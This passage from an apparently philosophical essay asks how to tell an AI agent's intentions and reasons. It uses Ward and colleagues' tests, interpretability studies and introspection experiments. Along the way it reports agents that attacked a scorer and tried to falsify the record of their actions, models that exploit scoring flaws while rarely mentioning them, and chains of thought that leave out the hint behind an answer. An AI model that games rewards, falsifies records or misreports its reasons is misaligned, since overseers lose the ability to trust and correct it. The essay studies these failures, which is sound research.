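Starting the fire is worth 5. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, so Bob intends to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car, doing nothing would be worth −1 and he would still prefer to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. If both the payment and the car's destruction were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 9, which is more than 5. But guaranteeing the payment alone is enough to make doing nothing better, so the car's destruction still doesn't count as intended. The last row shows that Bob also intends the garage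 to burn down, though he dislikes losing it, because a fire that started by itself would serve him just as well. The definition therefore counts both means and ends as intended.

### Mary's two reasons again

The definition does worse on Davidson's kind of case. Suppose phoning costs Mary 1, and she values pleasing her mother at 3 and borrowing the car at 2. Phoning is then worth

3 + 2 − 1 = 4

Not phoning would be worth 3 if Mary's mother were going to be pleased anyway, and 2 if Mary were going to get the car anyway. Phoning is better than not phoning in either case, but if both outcomes were guaranteed, not phoning would be worth 5. So the definition implies that Mary phoned for the sake of both outcomes, although in Davidson's example she phoned only because of the birthday.

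Ward and colleagues designed this part of the definition for cases like that of a donor who gives to charity because she wants to help, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, when none of these reasons would have been enough alone. It gives the right answer for her but the wrong one for Mary, because it bases Mary's reasons on everything she values, and people don't always act on everything they value. We could set the value of the car to zero for this decision, but only if we already knew that the car wasn't one of her reasons.

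The paper's *behavioural* version of the definition looks more promising, because it leaves out utilities. We actually guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. One example is a program trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not by itself enough of a reason for what it did. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

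Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it answered the question about aspirin. By the behavioural test, the model intended to get him an ambulance. In another conversation, the researchers told the model to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

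A third conversation shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. It probably refused because the remark made the request look dangerous, but the test, applied mechanically, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order to* teach him. The remark changed more than the outcome the experimenters meant to fix, so it wasn't an intervention in Woodward's sense. This is a constant risk with language models, since the usual way to tell a model that an outcome is guaranteed is to add words to its prompt, and those words may affect it in other ways.

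To test METR's answer, researchers would restart the agents from the point just before they joined the attack. They would give some a full account of the scorer, others the solutions they were looking for, and the rest nothing. If the agents that knew about the scorer didn't join and the ones with solutions still did, that would be good evidence for METR's answer. The investigators couldn't do this, because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents and barred even its own researchers from using it.

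The result might also have been unclear, because an agent that already knew how the scorer worked might have joined for the solutions instead, even if it had joined because of the scorer the first time. Back-up motives caused the same problem for Sehon and Löhrer's counterfactuals about goals, and the problem remains when the agent is a program that can be restarted instead of a woman. But restarting the program does let researchers look at what each restarted agent does after joining, such as which files it opens first and when it stops.

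### From the decision to the deed

These definitions assume that the agent has made a decision. Davidson's unnerved climber hasn't decided to loosen his grip. But if we entered the loosening in the model as his choice, it would satisfy the definitions, since holding on would have been just as good for him if the other man were going to fall anyway. So we have to know whether a movement was a choice before we apply them.

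The definition also leaves out how the decision leads to the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, by their definition, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. But in the real world the outcome may happen in some other way, as it does when the gunman misses and the pigs trample his victim. They acknowledge that they define the intention *with which* someone acts, which is different from acting intentionally, and the gunman did fire with the intention of killing.

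The behavioural version is also very broad. Ward and colleagues admit that, under it, anything that adapts its behaviour when its surroundings change may count as having intentions. They prove that the two versions agree whenever the agent makes the best choice for itself under every possible change and switches only when it gains by doing so. They suggest that GPT-4 comes close enough to this for the test to be useful, but the explosive example is a reason for caution.

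Others have tried to measure intention by degrees. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes an "intention quotient" for systems that choose under uncertainty, to help investigators decide who is responsible when such a system causes harm. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure what they call functional intentionality. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities:

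- purpose (it keeps to a stable objective)
- foresight (it anticipates consequences)
- volition (it starts things without being told)
- temporal commitment (it persists through interruptions)
- coherence (its means fit its ends)

The average score determines the system's level, and higher levels call for closer human supervision. In their hypothetical example, a system that drafts contracts and revises them without instructions scores about 3.0 and so falls in level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. They describe the test as a proposal that nobody has validated yet, and warn that systems might behave differently during evaluation.

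Because the test averages its scores, a system that scored 0 on volition and 4 on everything else would get 3.2, the same level as the contract system, although it never starts anything itself. That may not matter much for deciding how closely to watch a system. A larger limitation for Davidson's question is that the test measures how organised the pursuit of a goal is without identifying the goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would get the same score whether they were after the scorer or the solutions.

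### Does the written reasoning mention the hint?

METR relied on what the agents wrote, so we need to know how often a model's chain of thought includes what influenced its answer or action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by introducing a known cause. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or an answer key hidden in the data that came with the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer in the version with the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

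Claude mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and R1 in about 39 per cent. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out the hint, and often gave elaborate arguments for the hinted answer.

In another part of the study, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of questions. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of their chains of thought.

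The design meets one half of Davidson's challenge unusually well. Since the two versions of a question differ only in the hint, and the researchers allowed for answers that change at random, we can be fairly sure that the hint made the difference. It is less clear whether the hint was the model's *reason*. A shopper may pick the right-hand pair of stockings because of where it lies on the table, without seeing its position as a reason to choose it. If the hint affected the model in that way, the model left out a cause of its answer, but there may have been no reason behind the answer for it to report. If the model took the hint as evidence and then wrote down a different argument, it misreported its reason. The percentages don't show which of these happened.

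They also don't carry over directly to the Hugging Face agents. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without written reasoning, so its chain of thought may have little effect on its answer. An agent that plans over several days has to write its plans down, because it has few other ways of keeping track of them. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that it is much harder for models to hide what they are doing when a task is too difficult to do without written reasoning. METR adds that the agents showed no sign of trying to disguise their chains of thought, even while they were trying to falsify the record of their actions. So the agents were probably fairly candid, but that doesn't solve METR's problem, which is that most of them mentioned both motives.

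### Looking for the cause inside the model

Researchers can also look for causes inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. They broke its internal activity down into *features*, patterns that tend to be active when the model is dealing with a particular thing, such as rabbits or the number 5. They then strengthened or suppressed features to see what changed.

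In one case, the researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59. One set of features computed the approximate size of the answer while another computed that its last digit was 5, and the model combined these to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was that it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. Textbooks teach this method, but the model hadn't used it. Like the detective's list in Anscombe's example, the explanation was supposed to match what had been done, but it wasn't based on observing what had been done.

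Another case bears more directly on reasons. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4. The researchers found that it had worked backwards from the suggested 4 to get the 0.8, which its written calculation then used to support the 4. Davidson's causal reading of "because" would lead us to look for this kind of finding, since it distinguishes the consideration that produced the conclusion from one that merely supports it.

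In the paper's best-known result, the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, inserting a word this way worked about 70 per cent of the time.

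This is much better evidence of an inner cause than any model's self-report. The researchers changed the representation without adding any words to the prompt, and the behaviour changed accordingly. By Woodward's standard, the representation of "rabbit" was a cause of the line's ending in "rabbit".

### Is the rabbit an intention?

A representation can cause what it represents without being an intention. Someone who dreads calling her new boss "Mum" may do so because she dreads it. The thought of the word made her say it, but it was a slip. The rhyme features might have worked like that, just by making "rabbit" more likely to come out when the line was nearly over.

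The intervening words count against this. With "green" planted, the model wrote new words that led up to "green" and made sense with it, as a poet might after choosing her rhyme, rather than just swapping the last word of the old line. So the representation had some of the role that an end has in practical reasoning, because the earlier words depended on the word that was to come last.

Other features of intention are missing or untested. For Bratman, it is irrational to have two intentions that you know you can't both carry out. At the line break the model had both "rabbit" and "habit" active, though only one could end the line. They look more like options than like an intention to use either word. An intention also resists interference. We could test for this by planting "green" and then forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line. If the model still found a way to end on "green",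 the representation would be guiding the line, as Frankfurt's driver guides a car that he is ready to steer. If any such disturbance stopped the model from reaching "green", it would be more accurate to say that the representation pushes the line than that it guides it.

The model's choice of rhyme also lasted for only one line, while Mary's intention to play basketball can last all week. An AI agent can keep to a plan for days as well, but part of the plan is in its notes, so a search through its features for the intention might find only those it uses to read the notes.

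### "I didn't mean to say that"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would disown words they hadn't chosen, much as people reject Anscombe's question "Why?" about things they didn't do intentionally. He gave a model a sentence about a crooked painting and asked for the first word it brought to mind, but wrote the model's answer, "bread", himself. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually apologised and called the word an accident.

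Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but planted the concept of bread in the model's activity before the word appeared. This time the model tended to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for it, such as a half-remembered story that linked bread with a painting. Planting an unrelated concept didn't have this effect.

If the model's answer had depended only on the conversation, the planted concept should have made no difference, because the text was the same both times and "bread" was equally out of place. So the answer seems to depend partly on a check of whether anything in the model's own earlier states matches the word. A person who disowns a slip of the tongue may be doing something similar. The ability is unreliable, however. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected a planted concept only about 20 per cent of the time.

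The same experiment shows that a model can claim an output as its own when it never chose it. Lindsey wrote the word and planted the concept, and the model gave its reason only afterwards, so that reason can't have been why the word was there. People make this mistake too. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they explained why they had "chosen" that face, sometimes by mentioning earrings that only the rejected woman was wearing.

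Owning an output therefore doesn't make it intentional, in people or in models. The planted concept didn't make "bread" intentional either, because it was present when the model accepted the word but did nothing to produce it. In the rhyme experiment the planted concept did produce the word, but nobody asked the model whether it had meant to write it. A stronger test would combine the two experiments. Researchers could plant "green" before the line, let the model write the line itself, and then ask why it ended the line that way. If it answered that it had wanted to end on "green", and if suppressing the concept changed both the line and the answer, then the same state would be guiding the action and informing the model's account of it. Hunter thinks Davidson needed something similar for the climber, a common cause of the movement and of the agent's awareness of it. A critic could object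 that the goal was still the researchers', since they planted the word, but people can also act intentionally on ideas they get from others.
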